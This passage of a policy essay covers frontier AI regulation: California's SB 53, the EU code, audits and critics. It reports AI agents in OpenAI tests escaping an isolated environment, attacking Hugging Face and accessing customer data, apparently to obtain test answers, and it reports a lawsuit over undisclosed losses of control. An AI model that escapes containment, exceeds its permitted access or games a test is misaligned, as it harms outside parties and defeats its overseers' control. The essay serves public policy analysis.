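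The American state laws mainly bind companies that had already kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. The five companies that the laws almost certainly cover had all done so before SB 53 took effect, and SB 53 probably covers none of the six signatories that had no framework at the end of 2025.

The EU code could have more effect on Mistral, which signed it and would have to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk. Mistral may already have submitted one confidentially, so the absence of a public framework does not prove that it has broken the European rules. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, must still obey the AI Act when they sell a qualifying model in Europe, but they have to show compliance another way.

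The laws also apply to companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments. SB 53 covers a new developer once it exceeds the law's thresholds for computation and revenue.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, about 700 AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to obtain answers to the test. According to California, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

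California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares, such as when a factory poisons a river.

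The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) because OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards for testing and failed to watch them properly. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. Bonta's office alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The office also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

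OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies have had similar incidents, which is a good argument for rules that cover them all but a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

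The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", but its introduction does not name the company's Preparedness Framework, and its first page does not cite SB 53. The introduction presents the policies mainly as evidence of deception. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 through the ban on unlawful practices, which California courts let plaintiffs use to enforce other statutes.

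The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides for fines, but under the older laws Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. He also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) and to give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, so the order would matter far more than the fine.

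SB 53 is also a poor fit for the intrusion, because nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The intrusion would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and clearly increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute both. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it under the law's incident rules.

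### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 mostly accept that it is incomplete. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate early, but that harm may come first if they wait for good evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them choose their methods but requires them to disclose the evidence. Governments then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach. The Carnegie report credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

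Its contributors do not think the law is enough. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure the state learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties give the contributors practical knowledge of the subject, but readers may reasonably wonder how far they would go in criticising Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office.

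SB 53 is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case supports this criticism. Another company discovered the July attack, and the state then had to use subpoenas to find out how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Even under the Paris Agreement, experts routinely check each country's figures.

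California has passed two laws on AI audits since then, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 lets companies choose an auditor with state credentials, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### Fixed standards, or fewer duties

Some critics want the state to decide what is safe enough. Moses noted that no California law sets a standard models must meet before release. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set minimum standards. The plan would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors.

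A state limit on automated research would be hard to apply because compliance is hard to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not establish whether the company had crossed its own threshold for such research. An inspector can much more easily check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, or whether a company can shut down its agents, than whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Rules on these points would also have been more relevant to the Hugging Face attack than additions to a framework.

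Even mandatory audits would take time to do well. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want them, but that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and how their work can go wrong.

Other critics think state laws already require too much, or that states should not be the ones setting the requirements. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that Congress should replace it with a single national law. For example, a company could have to report the same accident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Companies can avoid some of this duplication, though. OpenAI has written one framework for both California and the EU, and SB 53 lets companies follow federal incident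 rules instead if the state finds them at least equivalent. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A further objection is constitutional. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries instead of suing. If courts accepted xAI's argument broadly, companies could use it to challenge SB 53's requirement to publish a framework, the part of the law that public scrutiny most depends on.

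The federal government may also intervene. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. New state standards would also take time, because California laws normally take effect the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.
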